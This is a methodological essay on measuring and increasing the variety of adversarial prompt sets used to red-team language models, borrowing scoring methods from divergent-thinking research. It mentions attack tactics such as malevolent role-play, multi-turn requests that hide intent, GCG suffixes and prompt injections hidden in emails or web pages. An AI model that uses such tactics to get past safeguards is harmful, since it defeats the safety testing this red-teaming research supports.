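# Measuring and Eliciting Diversity in Adversarial Prompts with Methods from Creativity Research

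## Adversarial prompt sets and the psychology of having many ideas

An adversarial prompt is an input meant to make a language model produce harmful or forbidden output. The model under attack is the target model, and the person, group or other language model that writes the prompts is the generator. Red teaming is the broader practice in which people, models or both deliberately probe a model for failures. A harmlessness prompt set is a collection of adversarial or sensitive prompts that developers use to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, or to train it to refuse them. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that a judge (a person or another model) labels as having drawn harmful output from the target.

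*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The practice spread to computer security and then to AI companies. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition does not specify who should do the testing, for which harms or for how long, and the six industry and public exercises that the paper compared differed considerably on these points.

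### Why a set needs variety as well as success

A prompt set represents everything that a hostile or careless user might type. Suppose 60 of its 100 prompts make the same request in slightly different words. The attack success rate then mostly measures how a model handles that one request. A model that has learned to refuse it gets 60 refusals, while a model that complies looks very unsafe because of a single weakness.

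Widely used prompt sets contain many near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of about 500 harmful instructions, are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. The safety sets contained far more duplication than the paper's baseline, GSM8K, a mathematics dataset in which some duplication does little harm. Each group of near-duplicates amounts to a single malicious intent, so an evaluator learns almost as much from a model's response to one prompt as from its responses to the whole group.

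*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work with adversarial prompt sets. One who had worked with BeaverTails, another common set, complained that most of its hundred or so harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Several warned that a set can seem broad even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words.

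*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) requires a safety benchmark to be diverse, as well as effective (its prompts succeed often enough to be informative) and able to separate safer models from less safe ones. If the prompts lack diversity, the results are biased even when the success rate is high. This argument rests on the purpose of a test and does not depend on any experiment. The case for variety in training is similar but a little weaker. A model trained on harmful requests paired with good responses may well generalise to other requests, but a thousand rewordings of one request give it little to generalise from.

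### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

The best-known early example of a large adversarial prompt set comes from Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Each attack was a conversation with a chatbot. Workers had instructions to "make the AI behave badly", rely on creativity, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They saw two replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each task of five conversations.

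About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks, an average of some 620 each. The other workers averaged fewer than 30. Prolific writers aren't necessarily repetitive, but the habits of these 50 people shaped the whole collection, and some workers reduced its variety by reusing a template. They asked for an insulting term for a certain group, starting with a certain letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker could write 520 prompts this way with little thought after the first.

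Ganguli and colleagues point to pay as a reason workers reuse a formula. Mechanical Turk workers are paid by the task, so they earn more per hour if a formula lets them finish tasks faster. In the dataset's documentation, the researchers describe many of the attacks as redundant and warn users not to treat the set as comprehensive. The 38,961 attacks therefore contain fewer than 38,961 distinct ideas, though how many fewer depends on what counts as the same idea.

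The crowdworkers also missed some types of attack. The target models had trained partly on Python code, yet no worker asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that they could get harmful output by asking the model to play a malevolent character, but the crowd's data had no attacks of that type. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they prescribed less to encourage creativity, and said they did not know where the right balance lay. The open instructions did produce some attacks that nobody had planned for, such as a small cluster about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways.

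The paper also shows how few ways there were to measure variety. Ganguli and colleagues thought their attacks were more diverse than those in an earlier set of about 5,000 conversations, but said they had not quantified this. They attributed the difference at least partly to having collected more data.

Anthropic soon began using language models to write red-team prompts as well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with 42,496 human-written prompts. (They cite the same dataset paper, which reports 38,961.) They then had a language model write 140,335 more by few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few examples and having it produce more like them. They used all 182,831 prompts in the first stage of training. A model answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a new model on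 the rewritten answers. In the second stage, they added 491,142 more model-written prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that another model judged less harmful.

By then people had written about 6% of the red-team prompts, and the total had grown nearly sixteenfold. The number of ideas probably grew more slowly, since a model that continues a few examples tends to continue their themes too. Whether ideas keep pace with prompts has since become a more pressing question. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 were automated.

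### Divergent thinking and its tests

Psychologists had been counting ideas for decades before anyone wrote adversarial prompts for chatbots. In his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, J. P. Guilford called the neglect of creativity by psychologists and educators "appalling", as Dacey and Madaus (1969) recall in *Creativity*. Guilford went on to distinguish convergent thinking, which narrows the possibilities to the best answer, from divergent thinking, which produces many different answers to an open-ended question.

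The standard test of divergent thinking is the Alternate Uses Task, which dates from 1960. The tester names a common object, such as a brick, and the person lists as many unusual uses for it as possible, typically within two or three minutes. In the 1960s, E. Paul Torrance built on Guilford's work to create a broader battery with both verbal and drawing tasks. This battery, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, remains among the most widely used measures of creativity.

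Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, set out the four scores that psychologists usually take from such tests:

- Fluency is the number of valid ideas, with duplicates removed.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories the ideas fall into, so that building a wall and building a shed with the brick count once, and throwing it counts as something new.
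- Originality is how rare an idea is in a stated comparison pool, for instance the answers of everyone who took the test.
- Elaboration is how much detail an idea carries: in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving*, a study of Parkinson's patients, a bare "doorstop" earned 0 and a doorstop to stop a door slamming in a strong wind earned 2.

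A more practical tradition developed alongside the tests. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. He told groups to aim for many ideas, withhold criticism, welcome wild ideas and build on one another's suggestions. He claimed that people produce more ideas this way than alone, and psychologists have since tested that claim.

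It is debatable how much the tests reveal about a person's creativity. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* cites several studies with moderate to large correlations between the Alternate Uses Task and real achievement in the arts and sciences. The correlations were lower in a fifty-year follow-up described in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, where Torrance scores correlated between .20 and .29 with people's later personal achievements, accounting for less than a tenth of the differences in achievement. Haase and colleagues treat divergent thinking as one sign of creative potential and far from the whole of creativity.

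This dispute matters less for prompt sets, because a red-teamer wants to describe the list of ideas itself, and the scores do that directly. The uncertain step is inferring something about a person from the scores, as psychologists do.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Writing adversarial prompts is like listing uses for a brick in the ways that matter most for measurement, since neither task has a single right answer. Feffer and colleagues classify red teaming as an open-ended generative task in their 2026 review, and they draw on creativity research for their hypotheses about instructions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 20 of whom thought of red teaming as exploring a space of possible prompts far too large to search in full.

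People also get stuck on one kind of idea in both tasks. Feffer and colleagues observed in their 2024 survey that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers kept returning to one area of risk because it easily produced harmful output. In Guilford's terms, the workers with the template wrote many prompts but showed very low flexibility, like someone who answers the brick question with a wall, a shed, a barbecue and a garage.

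The likeness weakens when the quality of the ideas matters. Psychologists define a creative idea as both new and useful, but divergent-thinking scores mostly measure newness, and nearly any use for a brick counts as a valid answer. An adversarial prompt has to get past a target that developers have trained to resist it, and people disagree about whether it has. Anthropic had three reviewers rate the success of each attack in a sample of 1,000. Together with the original worker, they reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a simple yes or no. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The two coders in *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, who sorted uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe into categories, reached between 0.76 and 0.85 on a related measure. Sorting ideas is different from judging success, so these figures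 are only roughly comparable, but a red-teamer has to make a difficult judgement that the brick task doesn't require.

It is also unclear whether failed prompts should be excluded from the count, as invalid answers are. A prompt that the model refuses is useful in a test set because it shows that the model resisted that kind of request, but it adds little to a set meant to expose failures.

Harms also differ in severity, while uses for a brick hardly do. A plain count of categories gives insults and weapons instructions one point each. One practitioner in the 2026 interviews had filled a dataset mostly with requests for illegal advice because they considered fake news about celebrities less serious. That deliberately unbalanced set would score poorly on flexibility. A diversity score does not distinguish this case from that of the worker with the template, so anyone who reports one needs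 to say which harms the set was supposed to cover and how much each matters.

The brick also stays the same from one test to the next, whereas target models change, partly because developers train them on the attacks that worked. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks, reports success rates up to nearly twice as high on earlier GPT-5 models. An unchanged prompt set can therefore become much less effective at exposing failures. One of the practitioners described the attempt to build a representative set as "kind of a moving target".

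Few studies have applied creativity measures to adversarial prompts. One exception is *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public challenge to red-team image generators. The organisers told participants they would consider the number of attack strategies, the types of unsafe image, the range of sensitive topics, the spread of meaning across prompts and the rate of near-duplicates, and they combined measures of these into a "creativity score". Only 25 participants submitted the five unique prompts needed to measure spread of meaning. Most of what psychologists know about producing varied ideas comes from people naming uses for objects or inventing products, so it applies to adversarial prompts only by analogy until somebody repeats the experiments with red-teamers.

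## Deciding when two prompts count as different

Before scoring the variety of a prompt set, a researcher has to decide which prompts count as different. Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same set and get quite different scores because one groups ideas that the other separates. Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot (2019), in *Scoring divergent thinking tests*, found that creativity researchers' scoring decisions vary extensively even for a single score such as originality, and proposed guidelines for making and reporting those decisions. For a prompt set, the natural order is to decide what to count, then what to merge, which features to label, and how fine to make the labels.

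### What to count

For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked a language model in 1,364 conversations, averaging 2.95 adversarial prompts each. The set therefore has 1,364 items counted by conversation, or about 4,000 counted by prompt. The researchers labelled whole conversations, using a scheme designed to capture combinations of techniques.

The conversation is the better unit to compare when an attack builds up over several turns, since each message may look harmless by itself. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had found that a model may refuse a blunt request for weapons instructions but supply them after several turns that hide the intention. Of the 22 practitioners interviewed, 19 worked on single-turn prompts and so did not face this choice.

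Neither unit is the same as an idea, which is what stays the same when an attacker rewords a request. There can be many more texts than ideas. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 security papers and found 2,521 distinct attacks after merging repeats. One of these, GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply, appeared under 29 names.

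Fluency is the number of ideas and flexibility is the number of categories those ideas fall into, so both must be calculated from ideas. Attack success rate can still be calculated per prompt or per conversation, as long as the number of prompts is not treated as the number of ideas.

### Merging duplicates and filled templates

Exact copies are easy to remove. For near-copies, researchers usually compute a similarity score for every pair of prompts and merge the pairs above a threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Intent Laundering* reports over 45% near-duplicates in AdvBench at a threshold of 0.95. The share falls to just over 11% at 0.99 and rises to about 89% at 0.85.

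No threshold is generally accepted, so the researchers ran the same check on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of math problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of those problems were unique, so a poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain AdvBench's result. HarmBench, another common safety set, had a much lower share of duplicates than AdvBench, at 16% with the same threshold, but the GSM8K sample it was compared with had only 3.5%.

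Similarity scores have a deeper problem that no threshold can fix, which is that they can reflect wording more than ideas. Many of them rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar content lie close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, and a score of 1 means that they point the same way. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked people and models for fitness ideas. Two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their ideas scored only 0.37. A model used similar words to propose a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and these scored 0.71. Any threshold low enough to count the fruit ideas as the same would also count the kettlebell and the jump rope as the same. Adversarial prompts probably have this problem too, since a writer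 can phrase one request as a poem or as a blunt question, or put two unrelated harms into the same stock sentence.

In *MUSERAG*, Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) use embeddings only to retrieve the groups of earlier ideas most similar to each new idea. A language model then assigns the new idea to one of those groups or starts a new one. The researchers tested this on 16,294 answers to creativity tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, where "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" should count as the same idea. The method should work for prompts too, but that is an extrapolation.

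Prompts built from the same template can be counted as one prompt or as many. If a researcher replaces the filled slots with placeholders before comparing prompts, the 520 possible insult requests from Anthropic's crowdworkers (20 groups times 26 letters) count as one. Whether they should depends on the purpose of the set. A test of whether a model insults some groups more readily than others needs all 20 groups but can ignore the letters. A sensible compromise is to count one idea and record how many variants it has.

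Written rules help with doubtful cases. Iyer and colleagues curated over 50 clusters of variant names by hand. One of their rules was not to merge GCG with a general term such as "gradient-based", because GCG is only one member of that family. They also separated different techniques that shared a name.

### Choosing the features to label

Once the duplicates are gone, the remaining prompts still differ in many ways, most of which don't matter. The useful features are the ones that might change how a model fails. Harm topic (what the attacker wants) and tactic (how the attacker asks for it) are the obvious candidates, and they work best as separate labels. Iyer and colleagues cross four targets, such as extracting private information, with six kinds of technique, which gives 24 combinations of labels, called cells.

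Researchers label the assumed user, the language and the setting less often. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook context and the specific user. One interviewee had asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Researchers who merge translations as duplicates would miss this difference, but counting each translation as a new idea would overstate the translator's inventiveness. Labelling language separately avoids both errors.

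However, each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Ten topics and eight tactics make 80 cells. Adding five kinds of user and six languages raises the total to 2,400, which is more than a set of 1,000 prompts could fill.

### A scheme with three dimensions

Deng and colleagues devised a scheme of this kind for their fitness products. Each idea gets exactly one label on each of three dimensions: industry context (9 categories, such as strength or recovery), psychological need (9, such as convenience or fun) and product form (10, such as an app or a wearable). That makes 28 categories and 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 possible combinations. They take three measures from the labels:

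- Categories reached is the number of the 28 categories that appear at least once.
- Combinations reached is the number of different three-way combinations that appear.
- Mean pairwise distance is the number of dimensions on which two ideas differ, from 0 to 3, averaged over all pairs in the set.

Their own example has a subscription for cardio training and a piece of smart equipment for strength training, both of which serve the need for progress. The two ideas reach five categories and two combinations, and they differ on two dimensions. Adversarial prompts need other dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same:

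| | Harm topic | Tactic | Assumed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Fraud | Role-play | Student |
| Prompt B | Harassment | Role-play | Office worker |

These prompts also reach five categories (two topics, one tactic and two users) and two combinations, and the distance between them is 2. Adding a prompt C with the same labels as A leaves both counts unchanged but lowers the mean distance to (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.33. Mean distance therefore reflects repetition, which the two counts don't measure.

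The count of categories also reaches its maximum quickly. With ten topics and ten tactics, ten prompts can cover all 20 categories but only 10 of the 100 combinations. In Deng and colleagues' data, 99 people covered all 28 categories but only 208 of the 810 combinations. Some of those combinations make little sense, though, so 810 is too high a target.

The rule of one label per dimension suits products better than attacks, which often combine techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) allows several labels per attack and compares two attacks by Jaccard distance, the fraction of their combined labels that appear on only one of the two. The distance is 0 when both attacks use the same techniques and 1 when they share none.

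### How fine the categories should be

*Measuring flexibility* (Grajzel, Acar and colleagues, 2023) points out that creativity researchers set the width of categories arbitrarily. A list of a dog, a trout and a sparrow scores 1 if "animals" is one category, but 3 if mammals, fish and birds are separate. A red-teamer likewise has to choose whether to count "fraud" as one category or split it into a dozen kinds of scam.

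The width of the categories can even change which of two programs looks more varied. Damianakis and Psounis used a taxonomy (a nested list of categories) with 6 broad classes and 34 techniques to compare several programs that write attacks on AI agents. In samples of 98 successful attacks from each program, CtH covered slightly more classes on average than AutoDojo (5.12 against 5.00), but AutoDojo covered more techniques (18.9 against 16.5).

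Finer categories are also not always more uniform in breadth. Iyer and colleagues divide their 24 cells into 507 detailed categories, but 60 of these are catch-alls that each contain ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, holds 126 attacks. Two prompts in that category may have less in common than two prompts from neighbouring categories elsewhere in the taxonomy.

Design researchers can combine several levels of difference by weighting them. *The influence of music environment on conceptual design creativity* follows an earlier scheme that gives a difference in physical principle a weight of 10, in working principle 6, in embodiment 3 and in detail 1. A version for prompts might give most weight to a new family of tactics and very little to a new wording. The weights would be arbitrary too, but readers could see them and try others. A simpler safeguard is to score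 the set at a coarse and a fine level and check whether the conclusion holds at both.

### Taking categories from a list or from the prompts

Researchers can fix the categories in advance or derive them from what people wrote. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, one practitioner set 22 risk categories before red teaming began, while another grouped users' attempts into six types afterwards. A preset list keeps the work tied to its goals and lets others compare results, but it may omit harms that nobody expected, such as animal abuse, which formed a small cluster in Anthropic's data. Categories derived from the data can include such harms, but deriving them requires more subjective judgement.

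Creativity researchers use both methods. For *Engaging in Creativity Broadens Attentional Scope*, the first author set 15 categories of uses for a potato and verified them with the other coders before scoring. For *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*, three psychology students derived ten categories from 200 of the 1,592 ideas that participants had for cardboard and metal boxes. Twenty students who did not know the hypotheses then sorted the same 200 ideas into those categories. This step is worth copying because people who did not devise the categories may find them confusing.

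Deng and colleagues combined the two methods. A language model first labelled every idea freely, which gave 49, 106 and 37 labels on the three dimensions, and then condensed these into 21 themes. The researchers revised the themes by hand into the final 28 categories. They merged "guidance" with "progress tracking" because products that correct a user's form fitted both, and they separated balance from flexibility because different products serve each. They removed "nutrition" from the list of health goals because it described the type of product rather than its purpose. They also dropped a fourth dimension, core function, which repeated psychological need.

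Prompt sets need the same sort of editing. A model asked to list harm topics might include "fictional stories", which is a tactic. When comparing two sets, it is also safer to derive the categories from both together, since categories derived from one set will be finest where that set has the most prompts.

### Checking the coders

Two people should label a sample of the prompts independently. If they choose from the same list of labels, kappa is a suitable measure of their agreement. If they form their own groups, kappa doesn't work, because the groups have no shared names and may differ in number. Bangash and colleagues instead use adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical groupings.

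Two trained coders sorted the same ideas by the same rules, but one made about 400 groups per task and the other about 231, a difference of 73%. The adjusted mutual information between the two sortings was still 0.66, because the first coder had mostly split the second coder's groups into smaller ones. Originality scores based on the two sortings correlated at 0.77, so the coders largely agreed on who was original. Absolute counts of ideas are much less trustworthy than comparisons made by the same coder.

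Two coders could agree that a participant's ideas fall into six categories but disagree about which ideas belong together. The potato study reports a very high intraclass correlation of 0.94 for flexibility, but this figure only measures agreement on the number of categories per participant.

Iyer and colleagues report that people who labelled the same 115 actual attacks agreed on the cell 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70 for the detailed categories. When a second language model relabelled 200 attacks, it matched the original labels on the attacker's target 94.5% of the time but on the full cell only 80.5% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about technique. Techniques seem harder to label than targets, so technique definitions probably need the most examples and checking.

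Deng and colleagues had two models label their product ideas, and the models' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.704. The human ideas covered 208 combinations under one model's labels and 224 under the other's, but the ranking of the experimental conditions hardly changed. Two models can share mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't replace a check against human judgments.

Safety filters can also prevent model coders from labeling adversarial prompts. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each attack three times, and the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls. They had to exclude texts left with fewer than two sets of labels, which removed 10% of one attack program's successes on their main benchmark and 5% of another's. Such losses can bias a comparison if the filter blocks one generator's most extreme prompts more often.

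### When the generator and the score share a taxonomy

A generator that works through a list of categories will score well on coverage of that list. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in the published taxonomy that had guided its construction. This coverage shows that the builders followed their plan, but it is poor evidence that the dataset is varied in any other way.

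Damianakis and Psounis had to deal with this problem. Their program, AutoPI, writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. AutoPI tries each of the 132 sub-techniques in a taxonomy called PIAtlas, and the researchers then use PIAtlas to count how many techniques succeeded.

Their main precaution is to label the attacks afterwards from the text alone. The labelling model does not see which program wrote an attack or which technique was intended, and a label counts only if at least two of the three labelling runs agree. Labelling attacks by the intended technique would have credited many with techniques they did not contain, since only 97 (73%) of the 132 successful attacks from AutoPI's sweep through the list showed the intended sub-technique.

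They also compare programs at equal sample sizes, because a program with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. They draw many random samples of 98 successes from each program and average the number of techniques found per sample. AutoPI averaged 22.9 of the 34 techniques, and PIMiner came second with 20.4. On a smaller benchmark, with only eight successes per sample, PIMiner averaged 16.9 and AutoPI 8.8. Equal sample sizes do not correct for the number of techniques in each attack. PIMiner's attacks on this benchmark combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's averaged 1.6, so a few PIMiner attacks were enough to cover many labels.

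The last check does not use the taxonomy. The researchers replaced each attack's goal with placeholders, so that only the method of persuasion remained, and measured the distances between the embeddings of the resulting texts. They also calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of distinct texts. With their main embedding model, AutoPI and PIMiner scored almost the same, with mean distances of 0.47 and 0.45 and a Vendi score of 9.7 each. With a second embedding model, PIMiner scored higher on both measures. AutoPI led with both models only on the harder scenarios, where the benchmark's stock attack had failed.

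The work that introduced PIAtlas also used the main embedding model, and the researchers instructed the model to represent rhetorical strategy, which is close to what PIAtlas classifies. The second model had no such instruction, so its less favourable result is more independent of PIAtlas. AutoPI's lead in techniques holds with blind labels and larger equal samples, but it is modest and still depends on how PIAtlas defines a technique. Labelling the same attacks with a taxonomy that was not used to write them, such as Iyer and colleagues' 24 cells, would be a stricter test.

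## Scoring fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration

Suppose ten people write adversarial prompts and a researcher sorts the prompts into cells, such as fraud combined with role-play. Writer A fills in one template 12 times. Six of these prompts fall in a cell that 8 writers used, and the other six fall in a cell that 6 writers used. Writer B writes six prompts, each with a separate idea. Two fall in a cell that 5 writers used, and the other four fall in separate cells used by 1, 2, 3 and 4 writers. Most readers would call B more inventive, but some scoring methods put A ahead or nearly level.

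Nearly all the evidence on how the four scores behave comes from tasks such as listing uses for a box, so applying it to adversarial prompts is mostly extrapolation.

### Checking validity and success separately

The standard definition of creativity requires usefulness as well as originality, but none of the four scores properly measures usefulness, so it needs its own check. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of eight creativity tests for language models, measures quality separately from novelty and diversity because random words would otherwise count as highly creative. Across 17 models, its novelty measures often had weak or even negative correlations with the other measures, which a single combined score would have hidden.

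The usefulness of an adversarial prompt has two parts, validity and success. A prompt is valid if a reader can understand it and it seeks something the set is meant to cover. It is successful if the target model responds with harmful output. Invalid prompts should be excluded before any scoring. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, the online supplement to the review by Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, does this with an illustrative list of 13 uses for a cardboard box, where "feed the box to your car" gets a weight of zero.

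It is better to record success as a separate label, because a prompt that one target model refuses might work on another. The researcher can then calculate each score twice, once for all valid prompts and once for only the successful ones.

Suppose nine of A's 12 prompts succeed, spread over both cells, and three of B's six succeed, each in a different cell. A has the higher attack success rate (75% against 50%), but B found three kinds of failure and A found two. Multiplying success by originality into one score would lose this information. A common attack that always works (1.0 × 0.2) would tie with a rare one that works a quarter of the time (0.25 × 0.8), although a developer would want to treat them very differently.

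### Fluency

Fluency counts only valid, distinct ideas. The cardboard-box list has 13 answers, but one is invalid and "growing vegetables in it" repeats "flowerpot", so its fluency is 11. For adversarial prompts, template copies within a cell count as one idea, so A's fluency falls from 12 to 2. B's stays at 6 because the two prompts that share a cell are different ideas with the same topic and tactic.

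Fluency scores are most obviously misleading when nobody merges duplicates. They also depend on how long people write for and how the researcher pays them. Even under the same conditions, a person's fluency can vary from task to task. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* cites correlations between fluency scores for different objects as low as .3 to .4 in some studies, though others found .57 to .71. A writer with many ideas about fraud may have few about harassment, so comparing writers on the same topics is safer.

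A language model's raw count mostly reflects how many times somebody ran it. The share of its prompts that are distinct ideas is more informative. By that measure A scores 2/12, or 0.17, and B scores 1.

### Flexibility

Flexibility is the number of categories reached. If the categories are cells, A scores 2 and B scores 5. Counting topics and tactics separately shows whether a writer varied the harm or only the method.

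Another version counts switches, the times a writer changes category between consecutive ideas. A's 12 prompts would contain 11 switches if A alternated between the two cells, but only one if A finished one cell before starting the other. The count therefore describes how someone worked. It could show when a red-teamer has settled into a formula, but it is meaningless for a set whose order has been lost. A stricter count, which ignores returns to earlier categories, always equals the number of categories minus one.

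The main problem with flexibility is that longer lists have more chances to reach new categories. Dividing flexibility by the number of ideas gives a ratio that is fair only between lists of similar length. The ratio works while A's copies are still in the list, when A gets 2/12, or 0.17, and B gets 5/6, or 0.83. But once the researcher merges the copies, A has two ideas in two cells and gets a perfect ratio of 1, as does anyone who writes a single prompt.

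Flexibility also ignores how evenly the prompts are spread, a problem that measures of whole-set diversity address.

### Elaboration

A coder scores elaboration by counting the details that go beyond the bare idea, then averaging over the ideas. In an adversarial prompt, the bare request could score 0, and each invented character, reason for asking or restriction on the answer could add a point. Word count is a quicker substitute, but padding raises it too.

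A set of prompts can be detailed without being varied. If A's template contains a story with five details, A's 12 prompts average 5 for elaboration even though A wrote the story only once. Hou and colleagues note that the verbal Torrance test no longer scores elaboration, and a red-teamer who cares only about variety could reasonably leave it out too.

Length is still worth recording because it affects other scores. In the data that *SemDis* analysed, people's creativity ratings correlated at .41 with the number of words per answer. If one generator writes longer prompts than another, a difference in their rated originality may partly reflect length. Comparing prompts of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

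### Originality as rarity in a pool

If m of the N writers in a comparison pool used a prompt's cell, the prompt scores 1 − m/N for rarity. A's prompts score 0.2 and 0.4, and B's score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Counting prompts instead of writers would make a cell look six times as popular because of A's six copies.

Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSESCORER*, a paper on the language-model grouping method described earlier, compare this formula with three others:

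| Score for one prompt | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: 1 − m/N | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Shared credit: 1/m | 1.75 | 2.48 |
| Uniqueness: 1 if only one writer used the cell, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiers: 3 if at most 1% of writers used it, 2 if at most 3%, 1 if at most 10%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

They found the tiers the most robust of the four when they checked the scores against human coders, creativity ratings and personality measures. With their best model, scores based on automatic groups correlated at .89 with scores based on a human coder's groups. But tiers need a large pool. With ten writers, even a cell that only one person used has a share of 10%, so nobody can earn 2 or 3 points. A score of 2 requires at least 34 writers, and a score of 3 requires at least 100.

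Calculating rarity by cell also misses differences within a cell. Every fraud prompt that uses role-play gets the same score, even one with a highly original twist. A researcher could calculate rarity from the merged ideas instead, but in a small pool nearly every idea would then be unique.

### How the pool changes the score

Uniqueness depends on the size of the pool. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, point out that most answers from 20 people will be unique, but many will stop being unique once another 200 people join. The original 20 then seem less creative although their answers haven't changed. A share such as m/N doesn't automatically shrink as the pool grows, but a small pool gives a poor estimate of it.

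*Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates how imprecisely a small pool of respondents measures an answer's frequency. Suppose 2% of a pool gave a particular answer, and a researcher wants to show that its true frequency is below 5%. With fewer than 200 people, the 95% confidence interval still includes 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 259 people. Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, conclude that typical pools of 100 to 200 people give unacceptably imprecise scores, particularly for highly original answers.

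Ten writers are far too few by this standard. When one of the ten used a cell, the same type of interval extends to about 39%. B's most original prompt scores 0.9, but its true score could plausibly be as low as 0.61.

A larger pool doesn't help if the new writers all have the same idea. Suppose ten more writers join and, of the cells in the example, all ten use only B's rarest one. B's score for that prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.45, because 11 of 20 writers have now used the cell. The scores for A's two cells rise from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7, so A's average more than doubles even though A's prompts haven't changed. This could easily happen if the new writers had all read the same article about jailbreaks.

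The pool should consist of people who had similar instructions, time and topics, and the researcher should describe the pool when reporting scores. Freezing the pool makes later scores comparable with earlier ones, but a trick will still count as rare after it has become common.

An idea can also be rare in the pool but well known outside it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. An attack might be rare in a pool of prompts from ten office workers even though security researchers described it years ago. Checking prompts against a published catalogue, such as the one Iyer and colleagues compiled, would separate the two kinds of novelty.

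### Human ratings

People can also rate originality directly, which doesn't require a pool. In Silvia and colleagues' 2008 method, participants list creative uses for an object and then circle the two they consider best. Raters score every answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative), looking for ideas that are uncommon, remote and clever. Only the two chosen answers count towards a person's score.

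In *A snapshot of creativity*, 226 students listed uses for a brick and a knife, with three minutes for each, and picked their two most creative answers for each object. Three raters scored all 3,224 answers, making 9,672 ratings in total. They saw the answers in alphabetical order, without knowing who wrote them or which ones the students had picked. Three other raters gave each person's whole list a single mark, which took only 14% as many ratings. Five broad personality traits explained 48.3% of the variation in the scores for the top two answers but only 15.5% of the variation in the whole-list marks, so scoring answers individually seems to have captured real differences that the whole-list marks missed.

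Ratings still depend on comparison because, as Grajzel and colleagues observe, raters judge an idea against what they have seen before. This matters more for adversarial prompts than for uses of a brick. Raters already know the common uses of a brick, but someone new to red teaming may be impressed by a role-play trick that appears in every published collection. Raters of prompts probably need to read a good sample of known attacks first. They also shouldn't know whether a prompt succeeded, or they may mistake effectiveness for originality.

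Pool-based scores also require judgement. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) note in *Rejoinder* that somebody has to decide whether "make a brick path" and "make a brick sidewalk" are the same answer. If only one person makes these decisions, nobody can measure how much the decisions depend on that person.

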